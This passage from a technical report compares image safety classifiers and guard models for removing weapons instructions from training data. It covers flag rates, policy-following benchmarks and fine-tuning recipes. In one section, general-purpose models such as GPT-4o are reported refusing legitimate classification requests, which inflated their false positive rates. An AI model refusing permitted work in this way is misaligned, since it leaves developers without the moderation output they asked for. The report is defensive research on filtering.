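| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 137,000 |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 193,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 1,013,000 |

Friedrich and colleagues found that, of the images LlavaGuard rated safe, ShieldGemma 2 also passed 98.8%, the Safety Checker 97.9% and Llama Guard 3 Vision 87.5%. These figures are weak evidence that the classifiers judge images similarly, because any two classifiers that pass nearly everything will agree on most of what they pass.

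The classifiers agree much less on which images to delete, which matters more to a curator. This overlap can be estimated from the published percentages. ShieldGemma 2 flagged around 45% of the 96,000 images that LlavaGuard flagged, and the Safety Checker flagged about 30%. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged over a million images in total but missed about two thirds of those LlavaGuard flagged.

The team repeated the exercise on 1.5 million real photographs from MONET, a large public collection of captioned images. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94%, ShieldGemma 2 1.07%, the Safety Checker 1.18% and Llama Guard 3 Vision 3.38%. Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers agree much more closely on real images than on synthetic ones is true of the images the classifiers pass, but they rarely flagged the same photographs. The four rates add up to 6.57%, only slightly more than the 6.1% of images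 that at least one classifier flagged, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs had a flag from only one classifier.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the Safety Checker screens for sexual content and LlavaGuard also screens for weapons, drugs and disasters. But the disagreement means that "remove the unsafe images" is not well defined until someone picks a model and a policy. It also means that combining several default policies mostly adds up their separate deletions. Combining them is unlikely to help much with weapons instructions, since nothing suggests that any of the four models was trained to detect procedures in images.

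### Why Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged so many

Llama Guard 3 Vision caught about two unsafe images out of 360 in one test but flagged a million images in another, which is odd. Friedrich and colleagues give no prompt or threshold for the model, so we can only infer the reason.

Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged ten times as many images as LlavaGuard in the training collection, where few images should be unsafe. But it flagged fewer than LlavaGuard among the pictures that the team's own generators drew for test prompts, most of which were designed to elicit unsafe images. For the generator trained on filtered data, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 9.2% of the pictures and LlavaGuard flagged 16.6%.

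Its taxonomy could explain part of this. Llama Guard 3 Vision has categories for intellectual property and privacy, which LlavaGuard lacks, and Chi and colleagues trained it to treat identifying a real person in a picture as a possible privacy violation. Collections of AI-generated art probably contain many celebrities and cartoon characters. That would fit the lower rate of 3.38% on real photographs, though web photographs also contain famous people and brands.

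The accompanying text is probably a better explanation. If Friedrich and colleagues put the caption into the user's message, or asked a question that Helff and colleagues had not asked, the model was performing a different task. *SingGuard* makes this more plausible. It reports an F1 of 0.83 for Llama Guard 3 Vision on a set of pornographic images, which requires a recall of at least 71%. LlavaGuard's test also includes sexual content and nudity, but Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall over that whole test was below 1%. The same weights seem to behave very differently depending on how the tester presents the image.

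Friedrich and colleagues have released their safety annotations to researchers. If these include the categories that Llama Guard 3 Vision assigned, researchers should be able to check easily whether privacy and intellectual property account for most of the million flags. In the meantime, 12.76% is not a usable estimate of how much of the collection is harmful.

### Training image generators on filtered data

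Friedrich and colleagues then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on four versions of the collection, which differed in their share of images that LlavaGuard had labeled unsafe. One version was the original collection, one had all 96,000 flagged images removed, and two had extra copies of flagged images. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

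| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and graded the results, which could have made filtering look better than it was. The other three classifiers gave different absolute rates but also found the fewest unsafe pictures in the filtered model's output. The filtered model's rate of unsafe pictures also varied by chance, from 11.4% to 20.1%, when the team repeated the training and generation with different random seeds. The averages were 17.7% with filtering and 21.8% without, so a gap of about four percentage points seems real.

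The whole effect came from the prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. With harmless prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe, whatever the training data contained.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. A model trained on one million images, including all 96,000 flagged ones, had a rate of 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the same 96,000 were among 7.94 million. A model trained on one million images with the original unsafe share of 1.2% had a rate of 21.5%, not significantly different from that of the full collection. Doubling the training time on data with a 0.6% unsafe share, so that the model was trained on each unsafe image twice as often, left the rate almost unchanged.

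However, most of the unsafe output remained after filtering. Even when the team removed every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. When the team trained only on MONET photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, 23.1% were unsafe. The team did not train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the benefit of filtering real images remains unknown. Friedrich and colleagues think that the generator can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. The low number of missed images supports this explanation, since at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed.

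Later training also reduced the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned each generator on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. The rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on the filtered collection and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the one trained on the original, so the gap shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3.

The weapons results are the most relevant to a curator, and they are rather discouraging. O6, the category for weapons and substance abuse, made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, more than any other category. Yet adding those images back only raised the share of generated pictures that were unsafe under O6 from 2.9% to 3.7%. With about three times as many O6 images, mostly duplicates, the share was still 3.7%. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, but adding those back raised the share of generated pictures with unsafe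 nudity from 2.7% to 4.5%.

LlavaGuard's policy may explain the difference. It allows weapons in legal and peaceful settings, so the filtered collection presumably still contained many guns. A generator could learn from those images what a gun looks like and then put one in a violent scene. If so, the experiment shows the effect of removing only some pictures of weapons, and the effect of removing a whole kind of content remains untested.

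### What the experiment implies for weapons instructions

*No Safe Dose* measured whether a generator draws pictures that a classifier rates unsafe, such as a convincing picture of a man threatening someone with a rifle. It did not test whether a model trained on these images could explain how to make the rifle. The two abilities may be largely unrelated, since an image generator can draw a plausible circuit board even if it has learned no electronics.

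Developers would be taking a risk if they applied the finding about shares to procedural knowledge and accepted some missed hazards as long as these remained a tiny fraction of the data. The lowest nonzero unsafe share that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, and weapons instructions are probably far rarer than that in an ordinary image collection. Learning a fact also differs from learning how often a kind of scene occurs, and Rathi and Radford's concern about a few missed examples would still apply.

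On the other hand, the high rate that remained after filtering may overstate how hard it is to remove procedural knowledge. A generator can combine a harmless person with a harmless knife to make a violent scene. Combining unrelated harmless diagrams into a specific technical procedure seems much harder, because the details have to be right. This would fit with the stronger results for text in *Deep Ignorance*. It also fits with Friedrich and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works best where a model needs specific visual examples, although their own result for weapons gives that idea little support.

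The study found that filtering caused no measurable loss in how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, how well they match their prompts, or how much people would be likely to prefer them. This is mildly reassuring, but these measures wouldn't show whether a VLM had become worse at reading technical diagrams, which is the main concern if a filter deletes too many harmless ones.

### What developers disclose

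Public descriptions of how training images are filtered mostly concern sexual content. Jasper AI's MONET dataset has 103.8 million image-text pairs and includes a "not safe for work" score. Friedrich and colleagues sampled 1.5 million of its photographs and found none with a score above 0.5, but their four classifiers together flagged 91,466 of them. Jasper AI may have already removed the high-scoring images. Such scores normally measure sexual content, so a low score is not evidence about weapons.

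The output of image generators also gives indirect evidence of what developers filter. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same test prompts to 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of pictures that LlavaGuard rated unsafe rose by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. They consider this consistent with developers filtering sexual content more than other categories. They also note that newer models draw more realistically, which could raise the measured rates without any change in filtering.

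Of the company documents discussed earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o system card comes closest to addressing weapons instructions, because it mentions removing CBRN material. That label excludes conventional weapons and is too broad to show whether an assembly drawing with no caption would count. The brief descriptions in these documents are weak evidence of what a company actually does. A developer with a precise filter for weapons instructions might well prefer not to publish the rule, since it would show people what to look for.

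## Prompting a guard model with a new rule for weapons instructions

No default policy targets weapons instructions, so the obvious next step is to add a rule against them to the policy prompt. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require retraining the model. The rule only helps if the model applies it instead of the policy it learned in training, and most published tests suggest that existing guard models often don't.

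### Writing the rule

A developer can prompt the model with a full taxonomy or a single rule. LlavaGuard's default prompt lists nine categories. *ShieldGemma 2* describes a prompt with one rule, followed by the question of whether the image violates it. A single rule suits this task better because, with nine categories, a "yes" could refer to nudity or animal cruelty instead of weapons instructions, and the unsafe score computed from it would be just as ambiguous.

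Google's prompt also includes an instruction that the model's decision "should not include any interpretation outside of the safety policy". This instruction is worth keeping because a guard trained on moderation data may otherwise flag any image of a gun.

The rule itself might read:

> The image must not explain how to make, assemble or use a weapon in enough detail for someone to follow. This applies to drawings, photographs and any text in the image. The image may show a weapon without giving such instructions, as news photographs, museum displays and cutaway drawings of where the parts sit usually do. The image may explain how to make things that are not weapons.

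The rule says "explain" because a photograph of a soldier firing a rifle does, in a sense, show how to use one.

The exceptions are based on a picture's content rather than its purpose. Moderation policies often exempt educational or historical material, which makes sense when the worry is that a picture will upset or incite someone. When filtering training data, the same exemption would let through much of what the developer wants to remove, because instructions are educational by nature and a scanned manual from decades ago may be as instructive as a new one.

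Developers have to decide how to treat some cases no matter how they word the rule. For example, a poster on how to unload a rifle safely explains how to use a weapon, so the rule forbids it. A developer who wants to keep such posters has to add an exception.

The rule also has to fit each guard's input format. SingGuard can take it as its only active rule, and *SingGuard* reports that some training prompts contained just one rule. For Shieldstral, the rule must be shortened to a question, and a separate instruction can set how strict the model should be. According to *Shieldstral*, about 30% of the questions written for its training images were inverted, like "Is this image safe from violence?". A developer could therefore ask both "Does this image explain how to make a weapon?" and the reverse, and treat contradictory answers as doubtful.

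It is less clear what an operator can change in LlavaGuard. Helff and colleagues say that users can extend its taxonomy, but Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, classify it as adjustable only within its nine existing categories. LlavaGuard's training favours the more cautious reading, because the only policy changes it included were categories declared harmless. Rewriting the weapons part of O6 is therefore probably safer than adding a tenth category.

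### Splitting the rule into observable facts

Song and colleagues used a stricter method to label PolicyShiftBench, their test of policy following. They had three VLMs answer simple factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a modern weapon or comes from a news report, rather than judge whether it broke a policy. A majority vote settled each answer, and a fixed rule combined the answers into a verdict. Their general social media policy, for example, blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport.

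The rule for weapons instructions needs three facts:

1. Does the image explain a process, such as how to make, assemble or use something?
2. Is that something a weapon or part of a weapon?
3. Is there enough usable detail for someone to follow the process?

A program then flags the image only if all three answers are yes. The correct answers for the four images described at the start are as follows.

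| Image | Process explained? | Weapon? | Usable detail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News photograph of a soldier with a rifle | No | Yes | No | Keep |
| Textbook flow chart for making aspirin | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Assembly drawing for a weapon part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Museum cutaway of an artillery shell | No | Yes | No | Keep |

The photograph of the soldier gets two "no" answers, so it would still be kept if the model got one wrong. The aspirin chart gets only one, so it is kept only if the model correctly classifies the product as harmless. That should be easy for aspirin and harder for an obscure industrial chemical. The cutaway also gets two "no" answers, but they offer less protection, because a model that mistakes a labelled drawing for assembly instructions will probably also classify it as containing usable detail.

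Requiring three "yes" answers lowers recall. If a model recognises each fact in a truly hazardous image 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it flags only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the hazards. Real mistakes overlap, so the loss may be smaller. To reduce this loss, a developer can compute a separate score for each question and accept a fairly low score as a "yes".

When the filter deletes a harmless picture, the developer can see which of the model's answers was wrong. The developer can also store the answers and change the rule later, for example to start removing cutaways, without running the model again.

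The third fact is the hardest to judge because deciding whether detail is usable can take expertise, whereas most of the facts that Song and colleagues use are visible at a glance. Replacing that judgment with visible signs, such as legible measurements, quantities or numbered steps, helps. Even then, a model given a shrunken image may output "no" only because the lettering is too small to make out.

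Song and colleagues report that their three VLMs agreed unanimously on 97.5% of answers. Much of that agreement was easy, because most of the 53 questions per image concern things that are plainly absent, such as pork or a tattoo. At that rate, the average image still had 1.3 disputed facts. The final labels seem sound, however, because people who applied the written policies without seeing the labels matched 88% of them in one half of the test and 90% in the other.

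One of the existing facts from Song and colleagues, in a category on brands and copyright, is whether an image is a product design, such as a technical line drawing or blueprint. This is close to the first question above. One policy uses this fact to prevent design leaks, but none of their policies combines it with the facts about weapons.

### LlavaGuard's policy exception score

Helff and colleagues tested policy following with what they call policy exceptions, the same kind of rewritten policy that they used in training. The prompt declares the violated category harmless, so the correct answer becomes "safe". The policy exception rate is the share of these cases that a model gets right. They combined it with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones:

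policy exception score = 2 × exception rate × balanced accuracy / (exception rate + balanced accuracy)

LlavaGuard's 7B version scored 89.85 and GPT-4o scored 77.29.

The policy exception score has a serious flaw because the correct answer to every exception is "safe". A model that calls every image safe passes all the exceptions and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so its score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 66.7%. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged almost nothing on this test and scored 66.92%, with a balanced accuracy of 50.28%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught far more of the unsafe images but scored lower, at 60.23%.

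The score does show the opposite failure, in which a guard flags images that the policy permits. ImageGuard, a guard model, caught 83% of unsafe images but scored only 27.00, which implies that it passed only about one in six of the images the policy permits as exceptions.

The score is also informative for models with high recall. LlavaGuard, for example, flagged 91% of unsafe images, and its score implies that it passed about 89% of the exceptions. If both figures describe the same images, it must have changed its verdict on at least 80% of them. So LlavaGuard responds to the prompt, at least when the prompt switches off a whole category.

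### Paired scores on PolicyShiftBench

PolicyShiftBench avoids this flaw by scoring boundary pairs, in which the same image is shown under one policy that forbids it and another that allows it. The test has 2,000 prompts for 265 images, and nearly every image is safe in some prompts and unsafe in others. Each prompt contains seven policies, one per risk category, and the image is unsafe if it breaks any of them.

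To compute the paired score, Song and colleagues group the prompts that share an image and a category. Within each group, they form every pair of prompts with opposite correct answers and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both prompts right. The score is the average share of correct pairs across groups. A model that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Guessing at random would score about 25%, or less if the score also counts whether the model names the right category.

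The table shows averages over the two halves of the test.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general-purpose) | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general-purpose) | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
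| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general-purpose) | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

The four guards are about as accurate as a coin toss, but their paired scores are much lower than a coin toss would get. They tend to give the same verdict whichever policy is in the prompt, so they get one side of a pair right and the other wrong. A filter built on them would keep deleting photographs of soldiers after the rule has explicitly allowed them, or keep passing assembly drawings after the rule has forbidden them.

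GuardReasoner-VL-7B's F1 of 57.9% is worse than it looks. Half of the correct answers are "unsafe", so flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7%.

The test puts some guards at a disadvantage. Meta did not design Llama Guard 4 for rewritten policies, and Google trained ShieldGemma 2 to check one rule at a time instead of seven. Both might do better with a single question about weapons instructions. But the results give a developer little reason to assume that a guard will follow a new rule just because its prompt can include one. Small models can score higher, since PolicyShiftGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained on boundary pairs, reached 72.1.

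### Why LlavaGuard does better on its own test

LlavaGuard's 89.85 and the low paired scores of other guards measure different things. PolicyShiftBench did not include LlavaGuard, but the closely related QwenGuard-7B, a Qwen base model trained on LlavaGuard's data, scored 9.6.

The most likely explanation is that the policies were changed in different ways. Helff and colleagues' exceptions turn off a whole category by declaring it "non-violating" in standard wording. LlavaGuard was trained on the same kind of wording, and its written rationales for these cases in training also ended with a standard statement. A model could learn to respond to the wording without using the rest of the policy. PolicyShiftBench instead changes the details of a rule. One of its policies for drugs and tobacco allows products on display but forbids pictures of anyone consuming them, while another forbids tobacco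 in any form.

SafeEditBench, the test Piao and colleagues built, supports this explanation and does include LlavaGuard. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's own test set and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the 62 pairs under five policies. Every image is safe under L1, which permits nearly all expression, while 59% are unsafe under L5, which forbids even a kiss. The table shows accuracy for L1 and F1 for the other four policies.

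| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 | 22.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 32.8 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |

(The published overall scores are somewhat lower than the plain averages of the five columns, but the ranking is the same either way.)

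LlavaGuard passed about 89% of the exceptions in its own test but only half of the images under L1, even though many of those were edited to look harmless. The wording seems to matter a great deal, since LlavaGuard applies a permission written in the form it was trained on but often misses the same permission in ordinary prose. Llama Guard's perfect score under L1 again comes from always answering "safe", as its zeros elsewhere show.

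In an example close to the museum cutaway, Piao and colleagues also showed QwenGuard a photograph of an antique revolver in a museum, under a policy that explicitly allows museum exhibits of guns. QwenGuard rated the photograph unsafe and, in its rationale, treated firearms as a violation in themselves.

QwenGuard had lost some of its ability to answer ordinary questions, as well as its flexibility. When Piao and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about cars in a street, it replied with a safety assessment. Its average on four general vision tests was 36.0, compared with 56.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Splitting a rule into factual questions, such as whether a drawing shows a process, only works if the guard can still answer ordinary questions. A developer should check this with a few plain questions before building anything on top of a guard. This loss may also explain part of QwenGuard's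 low score on PolicyShiftBench, which requires its own answer format.

SafeEditBench is small, and its extreme policies, L1 and L5, are deliberately odd ones that few real operators would want. They are arguably still the relevant policies here, because "allow every gun unless the picture explains how to build or use it" is also an odd moderation rule.

### Other evidence on new rules

The SingGuard team tested rule changes on 2,000 examples in four equal groups: unsafe content that stays unsafe under the new rules, safe content that stays safe, unsafe content that becomes safe, and safe content that becomes unsafe. SingGuard's slow mode, which checks the content against each rule in writing, reached an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

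A model that always gave the correct verdict under the old rules would score 0.5, because the new rules leave half of the verdicts unchanged. SingGuard must therefore have been right on at least 48% of the changed verdicts, and more if it made any mistakes on the unchanged ones. The gain is modest, and about a quarter of all answers were still wrong. A curator needs verdicts to change in both directions, since the soldier's photograph has to go from unsafe to safe and the assembly drawing may have to go from safe to unsafe.

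SingGuard was trained on the kinds of rule edits a curator would make. Its developers narrowed and widened rules, added exemptions, and changed what evidence a rule requires, relabelling the same content after each change. It is probably the best candidate for a prompted rule among existing guards that accept images, although its developers also built the test.

Google's comparison of ShieldGemma 2 with LlavaGuard provides some evidence on prompting a guard model with a rule that mentions weapon-making. The "dangerous content" test set has about 500 generated images, 67% of which break Google's rule. Google ran LlavaGuard on them twice, once with LlavaGuard's own policy and once with Google's single rule.

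| Model and policy | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, own policy | 67.0 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| LlavaGuard, Google's rule | 82.3 | 89.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 3, Google's rule | 75.9 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Google's rule | 84.4 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2, Google's rule | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.7 |

With its own policy, LlavaGuard had a precision of 67%, which is what flagging every image in this set would give, so it flagged essentially all of them. With Google's rule, it flagged about 73%. Using a single unfamiliar rule therefore changed LlavaGuard's verdict on at least a quarter of the images, mostly for the better. This result is more encouraging than SafeEditBench's and also supports asking one question at a time. However, the prompt format changed along with the rule, so the rule may not explain all of the change.

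Based on the published precision and recall, LlavaGuard still flagged about 39% of the harmless images under Google's rule. Those images came from the same generator as the dangerous ones and may look similar, so the rate would presumably be lower on ordinary photographs. ShieldGemma 2 flagged only about 9%, but it had trained on this rule and on images from the same pipeline, so its result does not show how it would handle a rule that someone else wrote.

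*Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test of adaptability. The test consists entirely of text written by language models, so it doesn't directly measure performance on images, though the score looks far better than any of the results above. A larger text-only model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, scored 94.1% on the same test.

That test's design is worth copying, however. It keeps the question fixed and changes the content, so the correct answer is "yes" for a passage about physical violence and "no" for a closely related one about kidnapping. A curator likewise applies one rule to many images. A model that is poor at switching between policies could still apply one particular rule well. To check this, a developer could ask the model the same question about weapons instructions for pairs of similar images, such as an assembly drawing and a cutaway of the same weapon.

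### How far the results apply to weapons instructions

All of these tests use ordinary moderation rules. The weapon rules in PolicyShiftBench depend on whether an image contains a modern weapon, an everyday tool used as a weapon, or a toy weapon. Its policy for schools blocks all three, while its policy for military history enthusiasts allows them. No policy in the benchmark allows images of a weapon but forbids instructions for making it. The results may therefore overstate or understate how well guard models would apply a rule against hazardous instructions.

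Results may be worse for weapons instructions. Song and colleagues found that models handled nudity and violence better than regulated goods, brands, private information and text in images. They attribute this to the finer details and more precise exceptions in the harder categories. Weapons instructions present both difficulties, since the correct classification can depend on small lettering and on whether a drawing is a cutaway or an assembly drawing.

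A curator, however, can use a single fixed rule, whereas PolicyShiftBench combines seven rules and keeps changing them. Assembly drawings also look quite unlike news photographs, so telling them apart may often be easier than separating a typical boundary pair. The hard cases would be technical drawings of harmless machinery, and none of these tests measures how often a guard would flag them.

### Choosing between a guard and a general-purpose model

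For a prompted rule, the evidence favours a strong general-purpose VLM. GPT-5.4 had a paired score of 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6, while no existing guard in the comparison scored above 10.5. Newer general-purpose models may well do better. The advantage comes from the strength of the model, not the lack of safety training, because small general-purpose models did about as badly as the guards. Qwen2.5-VL scored 4.8 with 7 billion parameters, 9.4 with 32 billion and 27.4 with 72 billion.

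General-purpose models also did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8, but made each answer far slower. GuardReasoner-VL also reasons but scored at most 10.5, so reasoning alone is not enough for a high score.

Even Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 50.6, got both sides right in only about half of the pairs. A sensible use for a model like this is to test the rule on a few hundred images. If a strong model and a human reviewer keep disagreeing about cutaways, the rule's wording probably needs work. If they agree but the guard model disagrees with them, the problem is the guard, and rewriting the prompt further may be a waste of time.

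General-purpose models may refuse to classify, a weakness that guards mostly avoid. When Chi and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 Vision with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two OpenAI models sometimes rejected the request for safety reasons. Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as a verdict of "unsafe". On user prompts, the false positive rate was 48.5% for GPT-4o, 68.1% for GPT-4o mini and 5.2% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. They do not report how many of these false positives were refusals, so the OpenAI models' rates may reflect refusals as much as poor judgment.

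The SingGuard comparisons score refusals differently, counting any output without a clear verdict as wrong, whatever the correct answer was. A model that refuses often will therefore look overcautious under one scoring method and inaccurate under the other.

These refusals date from 2024, and later models may behave differently. But a prompt about weapons instructions seems especially likely to cause refusals, because the rule itself mentions making weapons and a model is most likely to refuse the worst images. Counting refusals as flags would then catch some real hazards, along with an unknown number of harmless images that seemed alarming in context.

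A developer who runs an open-weight model can avoid part of the problem by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of a written answer. If both are very low, the model was probably about to refuse, and the constant α in Google's formula moves the score towards 0.5, which makes human review more likely. With a hosted model that returns only text, the developer can record refusals separately and send those images to another model.

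Asking the model for a description instead of a verdict is a risky way to avoid refusals. Piao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL tended to describe harmful images vaguely and leave out explicit details, which they needed a more permissive model to restore. A filter that used only such captions could miss the instructions altogether, so it is better to give the model the image and ask it the three factual questions.

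## Fine-tuning a guard model to recognise weapons instructions

If a guard model doesn't apply a rule that appears only in its prompt, a developer can fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the rule. A few thousand examples and a few hours on four or five GPUs can be enough. Assembling the examples is harder than the training, because pictures of weapons instructions are rare, labelling them takes expertise, and a large collection of them would itself be dangerous.

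The teams behind the published recipes wanted general moderation tools, and none trained a classifier specifically for CBRN images, but the recipes are still useful as templates. The six CBRN classifiers that Chen and colleagues built read text, though a developer could run similar ones on captions and on words extracted from images. The only model in the table not yet mentioned comes from *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which built its training set by filtering LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

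| Model | Training data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 4,571 examples | People |
| ShieldGemma 2 | About 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 web images | Gemini |
| SafeVision | Images filtered from LAION-400M | Agreement among four VLMs |
| Shieldstral | 54.1 million examples, 4.5 million with images | Existing datasets, with a model checking the labels |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 1.5 million examples, including 228,727 of images alone | For images, agreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o |
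| SafeGuard-VL | About 100,000 captioned images, then LlavaGuard's training set | Two VLMs for the captions, people for the rest |
| PolicyShiftGuard | 3,000 examples, then 1,908 boundary pairs | Three VLMs and fixed rules |

All seven teams started from a general-purpose VLM rather than someone else's guard model. A developer should probably do the same, because QwenGuard had lost many ordinary abilities.

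### A small dataset with human labels

LlavaGuard is the simplest template. Helff and colleagues had people give each image a category and one of four grades, from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe". Besides the policy exceptions described earlier, the team added examples whose prompts declared up to three categories unrelated to the image harmless, so the correct answer stayed the same. Without these examples, the model could have learned to answer "safe" whenever the prompt contained any exemption.

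The training examples also include a written rationale for each verdict. When the team asked a VLM to write rationales from only the image and the policy, they were often incoherent or ignored the policy. The team therefore gave the VLM a form with the human rating and category already filled in and asked it to write only the explanation, which they call a guided rationale. This makes the explanation agree with the label, but it can't correct a wrong label. Nobody checked the rationales by hand.

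Each training run made three passes over the data and took less than four hours on five A100 data-centre GPUs, or under 20 GPU-hours. On the team's own test, balanced accuracy rose from 61% to 91% for the 7B model and from 52% to 89% for the 0.5B model. After training, the two models were only about two points apart, so training mattered far more than model size on this test.

### Larger datasets with labels from other models

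Human labels are slow to collect, and most later teams replaced them with a stronger model's judgments. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Google describes giving Gemini 2 Flash the detailed policy and a few worked examples, and having it break each decision into smaller questions. Half of the training examples required the new model to answer only "yes" or "no", and the other half also required a short rationale. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 examples, or 256,000 examples in total.

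Google also generated images from borderline prompts, which it found by looking for disagreements between ShieldGemma 1, an earlier text-only guard, and a much larger Gemini-based judge. Leaving these images out lowered F1 on dangerous content from 93.7% to 91.3% and on violence from 85.0% to 82.3%, but made no difference for sexual content. The gain is small but probably worth having, and a developer could look for borderline diagrams in the same way.

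A classifier trained on another model's labels learns that model's mistakes. If Gemini can't distinguish an assembly drawing from a cutaway, a classifier trained on its labels won't be able to either. Gemini may also refuse to label some of the images, and sending images to a hosted model gives another company a copy of them.

Xu and colleagues used several models to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. They first fine-tuned a small image classifier on unsafe pictures they collected by hand, and ran it over LAION-400M to find candidates. They then gave four larger VLMs the definition of a category and asked whether each candidate belonged to it. They kept only images that got four "yes" answers.

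This is a sensible way to search a huge collection, but requiring all four VLMs to agree favours easy images. Suppose each VLM recognises an obvious hazard 90% of the time and a subtle one 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The filter would keep 66% of the obvious hazards and only 13% of the subtle ones. Wang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because they discarded every image on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o disagreed. For weapons instructions, the disputed images are likely to be cutaways and exploded views, which the classifier most needs to learn. A developer should send those images to a human reviewer instead of deleting them.

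After the first round of training, Xu and colleagues cleaned the data repeatedly. GPT-4o examined the new model's mistakes and updated the policy when they involved content the policy had not defined. The team then refiltered the dataset with a weighted vote of three VLMs and the model in training, whose vote counted for more each round. By the fourth round, filtering removed less than 1% of the data. Updating the policy seems useful for a rule on weapons instructions, since the mistakes would soon reveal undefined cases such as firearm safety posters. Increasing the weight of the trained model's vote is riskier, because a model that has wrongly learned to flag cutaways could gradually remove the examples that contradict it.

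Two of their other choices deal with the form of the answers. They wrote six question-and-answer pairs for each image, because training on a single safety question tends to damage a model's general understanding. They also changed the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss gives every token of the answer equal weight, so a long explanation can outweigh the verdict. Xu and colleagues gave the verdict tokens more weight:

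weighted loss = Σ (token weight × token loss) / Σ token weight

Raising the weight improved accuracy up to a point, after which the model overfitted to the verdict tokens.

### Changing the question instead of the image

Unsafe images are scarce, so *Shieldstral* reuses each one with different questions, each labelled with the correct answer, "yes" or "no". The hard negatives are questions about a related category where the correct answer is "no". For instance, an assembly drawing of a weapon could be paired once with "Does this image explain how to make a weapon?" (yes) and once with "Does this image show someone firing a weapon?" (no).

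The Shieldstral team added many ordinary pictures from object-recognition datasets as safe examples. To catch wrong labels, a separate VLM scored every image-question pair. The team used a more lenient threshold for violations, which were rare, so that the check would not remove too many of them. In datasets with more negatives than positives, the team repeated each positive with differently worded questions.

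LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, performed about as well as full fine-tuning. On one validation set, LoRA reached an F1 of 84.4% and full fine-tuning reached 83.9%. On another, the scores were 87.1% and 87.8%. Both sets contained only text, but the result suggests that a developer can start with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources.

### How PolicyShiftGuard learns to follow a policy

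Song and colleagues designed their recipe specifically to train models to follow a given policy. It starts with the factual labels described earlier, so a program can relabel every image whenever the policy changes.

The first stage of training uses 3,000 examples, each with seven policies in the prompt. The team shuffled the order of the policies and changed their identifying numbers so the model could not learn, for example, that the third policy is always about drugs. Two thirds of the examples are images whose verdict depends on the policy, and the rest are split evenly between plainly safe and plainly unsafe images. For the 7B model, this shuffling raised average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9, but the paired score on unfamiliar policies fell by 9.7 points, so shuffling alone did not produce reliable policy following.

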